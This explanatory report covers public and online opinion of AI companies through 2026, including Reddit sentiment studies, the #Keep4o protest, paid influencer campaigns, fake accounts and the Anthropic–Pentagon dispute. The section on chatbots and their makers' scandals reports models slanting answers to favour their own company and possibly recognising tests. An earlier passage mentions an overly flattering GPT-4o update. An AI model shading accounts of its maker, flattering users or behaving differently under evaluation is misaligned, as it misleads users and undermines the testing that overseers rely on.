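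A model release can also change who posts. In the 25 days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, posts rose from 119 to 2,253 and the negative share rose by 16 percentage points. Much of the anger came from newcomers who couldn't access the overloaded service, while other users admired the model. The increase in negative share therefore doesn't show that earlier posters had changed their minds.

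### GPT-5 and #Keep4o

GPT-5 was OpenAI's worst release for Reddit sentiment. On 7 August 2025, the company made it the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Over the next 46 days, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models was 10.3 points higher than in the 46 days before. That share fell by 4.3 points after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 that November.

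People who wanted GPT-4o back posted on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described relying on the model for work, about 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and some described both. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business. Another wrote, "I am in full grief mode today." Japanese users posted similar messages, and one quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning".

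Many posters objected to losing the choice as much as to losing the model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai found language about rights in 52% of posts that described the change as forced or imposed, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such description. The first group had only 31 posts, so the exact figure means little, and we can't tell from a post's wording what caused the anger.

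OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. In September, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whatever the user had selected. On 29 January 2026, it announced GPT-4o's final retirement, which took place on 13 February. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the movement through March and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the retirement. A language model sorted the posts it could interpret by their main subject. The largest category was OpenAI's response and whether people could trust the company (15.3%), just ahead of experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Nearly a quarter fitted no category.

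Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives such as switching to another company's model. Unlike the boycott campaign QuitGPT, #Keep4o wanted OpenAI to keep offering GPT-4o. Its supporters could trust the model with their private troubles while distrusting OpenAI, often because OpenAI had taken the model away.

GPT-4o also had critics. OpenAI had withdrawn one update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and it presented lower "emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5. One OpenAI employee called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon, which supporters took as contempt. Users described its successors as "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims with a clinical assessment of successive GPT models and disputed the usual explanation that the newer ones were less empathetic. It also cited a researcher's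 warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

### Trust slightly ahead of distrust

Another study of Reddit gives a more favourable impression. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examined 230,576 posts about generative AI, written in 39 subreddits between November 2022 and June 2025. It classified 31% as expressing trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither.

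Five paid volunteers labelled each post in a sample of 2,690, and the researchers kept the 2,227 on which at least three of the five agreed. GPT-5.1 matched these labels best of the models they tried, and they then used it to label the whole collection. It identified posts expressing trust or distrust well, but it often labelled neutral posts as one or the other and missed most posts that expressed both.

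Trust's five-point lead is uncertain. Among the posts that people had labelled, 979 expressed distrust and 812 expressed trust. The proportion expressing neither was also much smaller, at 17%, perhaps partly because volunteers were more likely to disagree about ambiguous posts, which were then excluded. It is safer to say that trust and distrust were roughly balanced.

Most of these judgements were about whether the technology works. The classifier found doubts about reliability in nearly nine in ten posts that expressed distrust, but a belief that AI has harmful or malicious intent in only about one in six. People gave their own experience as the reason far more often than anything they had read. This differs from the surveys in which people complained mainly about AI companies' motives and the harm they cause. People are more likely to think about motives when asked about companies than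 when posting about a faulty chatbot in a forum for its users.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Rahimzadeh and colleagues found nearly two negative posts for every positive one, while Pessianzadeh and colleagues found slightly more trust than distrust. Both groups found almost the same share of posts on neither side, so their results differ in how the remaining posts divide.

| | Rahimzadeh and colleagues | Pessianzadeh and colleagues |
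|---|---|---|
| Communities | 20, each about one company's models | 39, including broader ones about AI |
| End of period | December 2025 | June 2025 |
| Posts counted | Those mentioning a single AI system | Those containing a term related to generative AI |
| What they measured | Attitude to that system | Trust in generative AI |
| Favourable | 20% | 31% |
| Unfavourable | 38% | 26% |
| Neither | 42% | 41% |

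The difference in what the two studies measured probably matters most. Suppose a teacher writes that she plans her lessons with ChatGPT. Rahimzadeh and colleagues would count this as neutral unless she said it worked well or badly. Pessianzadeh and colleagues could count it as trust, because she relies on it. A complaint that GPT-4 has stopped following instructions counts against AI in both studies. Everyday reliance therefore raises the trust figure but not the positive one.

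Neither label quite matches trust in a developer. In one post labelled as distrust, a user complained that GPT-4 was slow and kept failing. That user may have thought OpenAI was honest, and was evidently still using the product.

The communities and dates studied also matter. People often visit a forum about one chatbot for help when it fails, while a general AI forum attracts more discussion of what the technology can do. Pessianzadeh and colleagues' data end before GPT-5's release and the months when anger at OpenAI was greatest. Labelling the same posts by both methods would show how much each difference contributes.

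All the headline figures count posts, so someone who posts ten times counts ten times. The 61,846 #Keep4o posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, and Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381.

### What posts cannot show about the public

The people who post about AI are not representative of the people who use it. Reddit's users are younger and more interested in technology than the average person, and only a small minority of them post in forums about chatbots. Researchers also can't reliably tell which posts people wrote with AI.

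Satisfied users have less reason to post than unhappy ones. If 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are unhappy with it, and 30% of them post about it compared with 3% of the others, the forum would receive 30 complaints and 27 compliments. Most posts would be negative even though 90% of users are satisfied.

The #Keep4o movement shows that a campaign can become visible with few participants. About 44% of American adults, or more than 100 million people, use ChatGPT. Even if every #Keep4o account had belonged to a different American, there would have been fewer than one account for every 10,000 of these users. Yet the posts drew 58 million views, and the early protests helped bring GPT-4o back. The size of a protest's audience depends partly on how platforms rank posts, so it is a poor measure of how many people agree with the protest.

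Morning Consult's surveys provide a rough check on whether forum opinion follows public opinion. The table compares the trend in Reddit posts with the change in net trust among American adults, in percentage points.

| Company | Negative Reddit posts | Positive Reddit posts | Net trust in survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +18.8 | −1.3 | −2.2 |
| Anthropic | −14.0 | +12.2 | +1.4 |
| Google (Gemini in the survey) | +14.6 | −1.0 | +6 |
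| Meta (Meta AI in the survey) | −2.7 | +12.5 | −5 |

The Reddit trends cover two to three years up to December 2025, while the survey covers April 2025 to April 2026. Reddit and the survey show the same direction for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for Google and Meta. Meta's results probably differ because most Americans know it as the owner of Facebook, while almost all the Reddit posts about its models came from r/LocalLLaMA. Hobbyists there run AI on their own computers and have reason to be grateful for models they can download free.

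## How social media platforms and paid campaigns amplify some views

One explanation for distrust of AI companies is that social media makes people hostile to them. It usually rests on four premises:

1. A small share of users writes most of the posts.
2. Platforms show hostile posts to more people than other posts.
3. Readers take what they see for common opinion.
4. Readers' own opinions then move the same way.

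The third premise is not strictly necessary, because an angry post may change a reader's mind even if the reader knows its author is unusual.

### The vocal minority

On X, about 10% of users write 97% of the posts about politics, according to TechSpot's summary of a paper by the psychologist Jay Van Bavel, Claire Robertson and Kareena del Rosario. They compare social media to a funhouse mirror because the people who post most tend to hold the most extreme views. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) puts the share of political posts written by this 10% at over 90%.

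In a Pew survey from before the 2020 election, cited by the think tank AEI, about 70% of American social media users said they rarely or never posted about political and social issues. Only 9% posted about them often, and these people leaned strongly towards one party or the other. According to UC Davis, researchers who studied 1.5 million Twitter users over four years also found that a small, one-sided group was much more vocal than everyone else.

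Reddit has a similar imbalance. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) draws on an 18-month study of Reddit, which found that 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment and that those accounts wrote 33.3% of everything on the site. A comment counted as severely toxic if Google's Perspective software predicted that nine in ten readers would find it hateful, aggressive or disrespectful.

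That third of the content includes all the harmless things these accounts wrote. People who write thousands of comments also have more chances to write a toxic one, so heavy posters would dominate the group even if they were no ruder than others. Ordinary rudeness comes from many more people than severe abuse does. The share of accounts that posted a toxic comment rises from 3.1% to 33.1% if a comment counts as toxic when half of readers would object.

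A small example shows how a minority can dominate what people read. Suppose a forum has 1,000 users and 3,000 posts, and 30 of the users (3%) write 1,000 of the posts. They write about 33 posts each, while the other 970 users write about two each. Suppose also that all 30 heavy posters are hostile to AI companies, compared with 10% of everyone else, and that the platform shows each hostile post to twice as many people as any other post. If an ordinary post gets one view, the totals are:

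| | Hostile | All | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 127 | 1,000 | 13% |
| Posts | 1,200 | 3,000 | 40% |
| Views | 2,400 | 4,200 | 57% |

One user in eight is hostile, but more than half of the posts people read are hostile. If the 30 heavy posters were AI enthusiasts instead, hostile posts would make up only 7% of the total, and the forum would seem friendlier to AI companies than its users are. A vocal minority can therefore distort apparent opinion in either direction. On Reddit, communities that defend AI are at least as abusive as those that oppose it.

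### What engagement ranking promotes

Engagement ranking means ordering a feed by how likely the user is to react to each post. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Angry replies count as replies, so a post that half its readers hate can still rank highly.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested which tweets this system favoured. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. The newest tweets served as a baseline, since people who follow angry accounts would see angry tweets under any system. Participants judged all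 the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average ranked political tweet would be angrier than about 77% of political tweets in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, the average ranked tweet would be more hostile towards opponents than about 59% of chronological ones, a modest difference.

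Users rated the political tweets that the ranking picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, although they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed from the tweets that people said they wanted, it contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same, so some of the demand for it comes from readers, not just from the ranking.

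The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the platform has since changed how it ranks posts. Elon Musk announced in October 2025 that Grok reads every post to recommend content (Finke and Casper, 2026, *Corporate Loyalty*).

In a later experiment on X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Milli and colleagues. The posts in the experiment had already passed through X's ranking, which would have dropped moderate posts that few people were likely to engage with.

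### Mistaking the loudest for the majority

People greatly overestimate how many others behave badly online. Lee and colleagues explained the Reddit study to 295 Americans and asked them to guess its results. On average, they guessed that 38% of accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, when the true figure was 3%. They also guessed that those accounts wrote 38% of all content, which was close to the true figure of 33%.

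In a second study, 185 people sorted sample comments into toxic and not toxic, and their answers mostly matched the software's. All but eight of them still overestimated the number of toxic accounts, so a misunderstanding of "toxic" doesn't explain the error. But the size of the error depends on the strict threshold. Under the looser definition, the average guess across all three of the paper's studies, about 41%, would be only eight points too high.

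William Brady and colleagues (2023) found that people also overestimate the moral outrage in online posts, which inflates their beliefs about hostility between groups. Such errors contribute to perceived polarisation, which a 2022 review by Fernbach and a colleague attributes to three habits: sorting people into two camps, oversimplifying their views, and letting emotion exaggerate the difference. They argue that this misperception makes compromise harder and so helps create real division.

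A feed full of hostile posts about AI companies would mislead readers more about how strongly people feel than about which side is larger. Most Americans do lack confidence in the companies, as the posts would suggest, but only about a fifth have no confidence at all. Many people expect AI to do equal good and harm, and they are the least likely to appear in online arguments.

### Whether readers' own opinions change

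The largest experiments found little effect on opinion. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. According to Milli and colleagues, the change had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other party, measured between two weeks and three months after the start. A related experiment found that reshared posts spread political news but had no detectable effect on people's beliefs or opinions.

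Piccardi and colleagues suspected that those changes were too blunt, because a chronological feed can still contain many hostile posts. They built a browser extension that reordered X's feed as the page loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Before the reordering, such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

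In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study, which reordered feeds on the last seven days. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and a separate one added more of them. Each had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 before and after.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
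|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Posts moved per person per day | 85 | 11 |
| Change in warmth | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | +0.2 to +4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The later version of the paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, puts both effects at about two points. The researchers compared this with about three years of growth in hostility between the parties, which makes it sound large for a week's reading. But the confidence intervals almost reach zero. It is also odd that adding 11 posts a day had as large an effect as demoting 85. The added posts may have stood out more, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

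The posts also affected people's moods. Ratings of anger while reading fell by about five points out of 100 among people shown fewer hostile posts and rose by about five among those shown more. But in a survey the day after the study, neither group's reported emotions over the week differed significantly from those of its controls. Most participants had not noticed any change to their feed, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

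Van Bavel described a longer-lasting effect in a PBS interview in October 2024. His team paid people a few dollars to unfollow highly partisan accounts on X. After a few weeks, they were free to follow those accounts again, but most did not, and their hostility towards the other party was still lower up to 11 months later. The effect may have lasted because unfollowing, unlike a reordered feed, continues after the experiment ends.

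Correcting people's false beliefs about other users seems to have less effect. In their third study, Lee and colleagues told some of their 611 participants how few accounts post toxic comments, while a control group read about the history of Reddit. The participants who learned this felt better and saw less moral decline in the country than the control group did, but they were no less cynical about other people and no more trusting of them.

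All these experiments changed the feeds or beliefs of a few people while everyone else's stayed the same, so they would miss any effect that works through the whole platform. For example, if engagement ranking rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, which would then appear in chronological feeds too.

### How far this applies to AI

The data on AI described so far directly support only the first premise. For example, a fairly small group of accounts produced the large #Keep4o protest. Milli and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues studied American party politics, and Lee and colleagues studied toxic comments and false news. None of them measured what people thought of AI companies.

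Opinions of AI companies might be easier to change than feelings about a political party. People often stay loyal to a party for decades, but most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, so a few posts could be enough to form one. However, much of the abuse in Reddit arguments about AI targets other users. If the results from party politics carry over, reading that abuse should make people dislike the other side more, but not necessarily make them distrust OpenAI.

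The timing doesn't fit a simple version of the theory either. Monthly posts in the Reddit communities that argue over AI grew 38-fold between January 2023 and January 2026, but Americans were no more concerned about AI in 2026 than in 2023. This is weak evidence, because Reddit is only one platform and few Americans read those communities. The theory fits young adults better, since they use social media heavily and have become much more worried since 2024, but their growing pessimism about jobs could also explain that.

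An older theory gives social media a smaller role. In 1988, the geographer Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, proposed the *social amplification of risk*. They argued that people learn about most hazards second-hand, from journalists, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends, who can make a danger seem larger or smaller when they describe it. The public reaction can have consequences far beyond the original harm. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths but led to stricter rules and heavy costs for the whole industry.

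Amplification can spread a view without exaggerating it, and may bring attention to a serious risk that would otherwise go unnoticed because nobody with an audience talks about it. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images probably reached many people who had never used Grok, through news reports and other people's posts. Ranking would have influenced how far it spread, as would editors, politicians and rival companies. Some people also spread views about AI for money.

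### Paid persuasion for the industry

The best-funded campaign supports the AI industry. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it started in 2025 and that its backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) describes the rest of the network: one super PAC that supports Democrats, another that supports Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors and has said it holds $50 million in cash.

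Many of the network's election adverts say little about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. One praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune noted that a Gober advert did not mention AI explicitly, only his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Adverts like these may help elect candidates who favour the industry, but they are unlikely to improve anyone's opinion of AI. By late October, AI super PACs were changing tactics after a backlash in both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

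Build American AI tries to influence opinion more directly. The journalist Taylor Lorenz discovered one of its campaigns when the marketing agency SM4 invited her to join it. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reprints parts of her *WIRED* investigation. Agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Suggested lines included "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

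The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, and the organisers then sought left-leaning political commentators and men. One mother in Virginia told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. She and another influencer labelled their videos as adverts but did not name the client, so viewers could not tell that the money came from a group with ties to an AI developer.

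Build American AI also says it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on adverts asking people to sign up, which people had viewed 10 to 12 million times by early March. If nearly all the supporters came from these adverts, each cost about a dollar, and roughly one view in 20 or 25 produced a sign-up. The supporters may be sincere, but their number depends on how many adverts the group bought, so it is weak evidence of how many Americans agree.

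*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) offers a theoretical reason campaigners might avoid arguing about AI itself. In its model, a ruling group needs majority support, and large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones. If the cost rises with the square of the shift, cutting the share of Americans who want more AI regulation from 71% to 50% would cost 441 times as much as a one-point shift. Talking about China or MAGA could be a cheaper way to win the same votes in Congress, but the model doesn't include that option, and Kunievsky did not test the model on real campaigns. Kunievsky himself concludes that a ruling group often gains from an evenly divided public, because a small push can then win a majority for whichever policy the group later wants.

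### Campaigns that attack AI developers

Some paid posts attack AI companies. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, traced at least two dozen campaigns about AI to a marketing firm called Urban Legend. More than 80 influencers on X had probably received money to share articles. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and not loyal enough to the Trump administration, and that the administration was right about China and AI chips. Only three of the articles urged caution about AI.

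The investigator, Philip Dowdell, identified the campaigns from their links, which sent readers through a tracking address that recorded the influencer and campaign before taking them to an article. Many of the final web addresses named "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and an archived copy of Urban Legend's software included a promise to pay influencers for results such as clicks. This is strong evidence that the firm ran the campaigns, but the evidence about who paid for them is much weaker. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group with links to Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks. Urban Legend declined to comment.

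Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the government had its own campaign, in which officials were using memes to portray effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members work on reducing the dangers of AI.

Supporters of stricter rules spend money too. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* describes Public First, a rival to Leading the Future that planned to raise at least $50 million and support candidates from both parties. Public First doesn't have to disclose its donors either, but the AI developer Anthropic gave it $20 million. A founder of another AI developer supports the Leading the Future network.

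The organisers of the QuitGPT boycott say they have more than 50 groups asking politicians to refuse money from the super PAC Leading the Future. They write on their website, *Bleeding the Future*, that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, but the backers they name, including Brockman, are individuals. A reader who trusts ChatGPT but has never heard of Brockman will react differently to those two descriptions.

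Most of the detailed investigations here concern groups that support the industry or the administration, which may partly reflect who investigates. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which scrutinises AI companies, and the Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies. The number of exposed campaigns on each side is therefore a poor measure of how much each side uses these methods.

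### Fake accounts

The best-documented fake accounts criticised the American AI industry. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. People in the first group used Chinese prompts to request posts in which they could pose as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) reports that these posts criticised data centres and appeared on several platforms. The second group produced short comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy and tariffs, according to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026).

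OpenAI can see what its users type, so it is well placed to detect such accounts. But it also needs data centres and benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) pointed out that the report echoed what others in the technology industry had been saying. As the campaign's name suggests, its operators were joining an argument that Americans had started. The fake posts complained that data centres raise electricity bills, which already worried many Americans, and Ecarma wrote that most voters in both parties oppose the building boom.

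Critics accuse Leading the Future of similar deception. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* cites reporting by Lorenz and the Midas Project on anonymous accounts tied to people connected to the super PAC. The accounts mocked critics of the industry and attacked politicians who wanted stronger rules. QuitGPT alleges that one of them, "Jonathan Doomer", posed as an activist worried about AI and called for political violence to discredit real activists. The Midas Project also linked the super PAC to a news site whose reporters were AI bots.

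These accusations come from the network's opponents, and ties to "people connected to" an organisation don't show that its leaders ordered or paid for the posts. If the Doomer allegation is true, the account distorted the debate in a way that a paid advert does not, because anyone who used its posts to judge what AI's critics believe was reading views invented by the critics' opponents.

### Chatbots and their makers' scandals

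AI companies also have a newer way to influence opinion, because people can ask a chatbot about the company that made it. Finke and Casper tested whether models describe their makers' scandals too kindly. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis with the most striking result.

They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the *New York Times* and from links popular on Hacker News. They then asked 21 models, three from each company, 25 kinds of question about the stories, such as whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other language models graded how favourable each answer was to the company, from 1 to 5, without being told which model had written it.

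A simple average would be misleading, since some models are kinder about everybody and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore used this equation:

score = average + model + story + grader + question + θ × own company + chance

The terms for model, story, grader and question account for the usual effect of each. θ measures how much more favourably a company's models answer about that company than these effects would predict. It would be 1 if a company's models gave entirely favourable answers about their own maker and entirely unfavourable ones about everyone else. The last column below converts θ into points on the five-point scale.

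| Company | θ | 95% confidence interval | Points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.1 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.0 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | 0.0 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | 0.0 |

The bias is very unlikely to be due to chance for the first four companies, and there is no good evidence of it for the other three. One extreme example involved an article about how Grok had consulted Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. When asked whether the user should treat xAI differently as a result, Grok 4.3 replied, "No changes needed", and called the episode "a transient reasoning quirk". Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable, so most answers were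 less one-sided.

The study can't show why the bias exists. A company could train it in on purpose, or it could arise by accident, for example if the training data include cheerful writing by the company's staff. Finke and Casper's third possibility is that a model develops an unintended goal of protecting its maker. They point out that Anthropic, in its published principles for Claude, tells it to be cautious about harming the company's reputation. But that passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and its writers may not have meant it to cover a frank summary of a news story.

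At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least biased. The companies may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at detecting tests. At least 23 answers from Claude models included suspicions of this kind, mostly because the models treated news more recent than their training data as doubtful. In those cases, the suspicion may have increased the bias, because Claude was dismissing a true story about Anthropic as possibly fake.

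Finke and Casper did not measure whether biased answers change users' opinions. ChatGPT is by far the most popular chatbot in the United States, and OpenAI's bias was the smallest of the four. A bias of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale would be hard for any one user to notice. But it favours the companies each time someone asks about a scandal, and the answer is not labelled as a sponsored video would be.

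## Two disputes that tested AI companies' reputations in 2026

The experiments on social media feeds measured feelings about political parties, so they can't show whether online argument changes what people think of an AI company. Two disputes in 2026 come closer to testing this. In February and March, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models, and OpenAI signed a deal instead. In the autumn, people who worried about the dangers of AI accused both companies of recklessness, and then singled out Anthropic.

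### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Anthropic sold its model Claude to the US military on condition that nobody used it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. The dispute then moved quickly, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an appeals court's account, and *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

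| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to accept the terms |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that he is designating the company a "supply chain risk"; hours later, OpenAI announces its own deal |
| 2 March | OpenAI adds stronger wording on surveillance to its contract |
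| 3 March | Hegseth makes the designation formal |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two federal courts |
| 26 March | A judge in California rules for Anthropic |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds it by two votes to one |

Anthropic was the first American company to receive this designation, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) covers the spring rulings.

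Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on principle and to autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He noted that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to power them.

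The government argued that the military couldn't depend on a supplier that might withdraw its product over "ideological" views (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The appeals court accepted a version of this argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In the summer, however, the California judge had found that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The two cases concern different procurement rules, so one ruling does not cancel the other.

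OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a ban on using its technology for high-stakes automated decisions. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve its own security-cleared staff. The company also said it wanted to calm the conflict, had asked the Pentagon to offer other developers the same terms, and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

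But OpenAI's contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The original wording didn't mention commercially purchased data, Amodei's main example of legal surveillance, but the 2 March version did. A government official said Anthropic had rejected the same compromise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

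The companies therefore disagreed more about whether existing law and technical controls were enough to prevent wrongful uses than about which uses were wrong. Many users saw a much wider difference, between a company that stood up to the military and one that gave in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*.

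Anthropic also had critics outside the government. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that Amodei "caused this mess" by exaggerating what AI could do. She agreed with him that the technology wasn't fit for weapons, but said Anthropic was half to blame for the Pentagon's belief that it was.

### How many people left ChatGPT

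On Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before (a 295% increase), according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published by the app-data company Sensor Tower. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days.

Lee didn't publish the number of uninstalls, and a large percentage rise from a small number can still be a small number. Suppose 50 million Americans have the app and the Friday was a normal day. The effect then depends on how many of them usually delete it:

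| Usual uninstalls per day | Uninstalls on 28 February | Extra uninstalls over four days | Extra uninstalls as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 98,750 | 200,000 | 0.4% |
| 50,000 | 197,500 | 400,000 | 0.8% |
| 250,000 | 987,500 | 2,000,000 | 4% |

These figures are hypothetical, but every row contains the same 295% jump. Deleting an app also doesn't close the account, and some people who deleted it may have kept using the website or reinstalled the app a week later.

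Large percentage increases in an app's bad reviews can start from a low base. ChatGPT's one-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775% on the Saturday, 100% on the Sunday and 480% on the Monday, when it received just over 5,000. Based on these increases, it had received only about 50 on the Friday.

Usage changed much less than uninstalls. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but were only 2% lower than in the previous week, so the usual weekend lull probably explains much of the fall. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

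The change was far larger for Claude, because it started small. Its US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and 51% on 28 February, doubling in two days. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time, though ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large.

Data companies' estimates differ on the smaller changes. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's US downloads fell by 5% on 1 March. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's downloads rose by nearly 4% that day to about 312,000, compared with 186,000 for Claude, according to Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off*.

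Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute. It ranked 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January, then rose sharply after Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts mocking OpenAI for putting adverts in ChatGPT. From August 2025 to February 2026, ChatGPT's share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 57% to 42%. Google's Gemini, which was not involved in the Pentagon dispute, gained most of that share, rising from 13% to 25%.

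### What QuitGPT counted

Activists started the QuitGPT boycott before OpenAI's deal, when records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported at the time that 17,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions.

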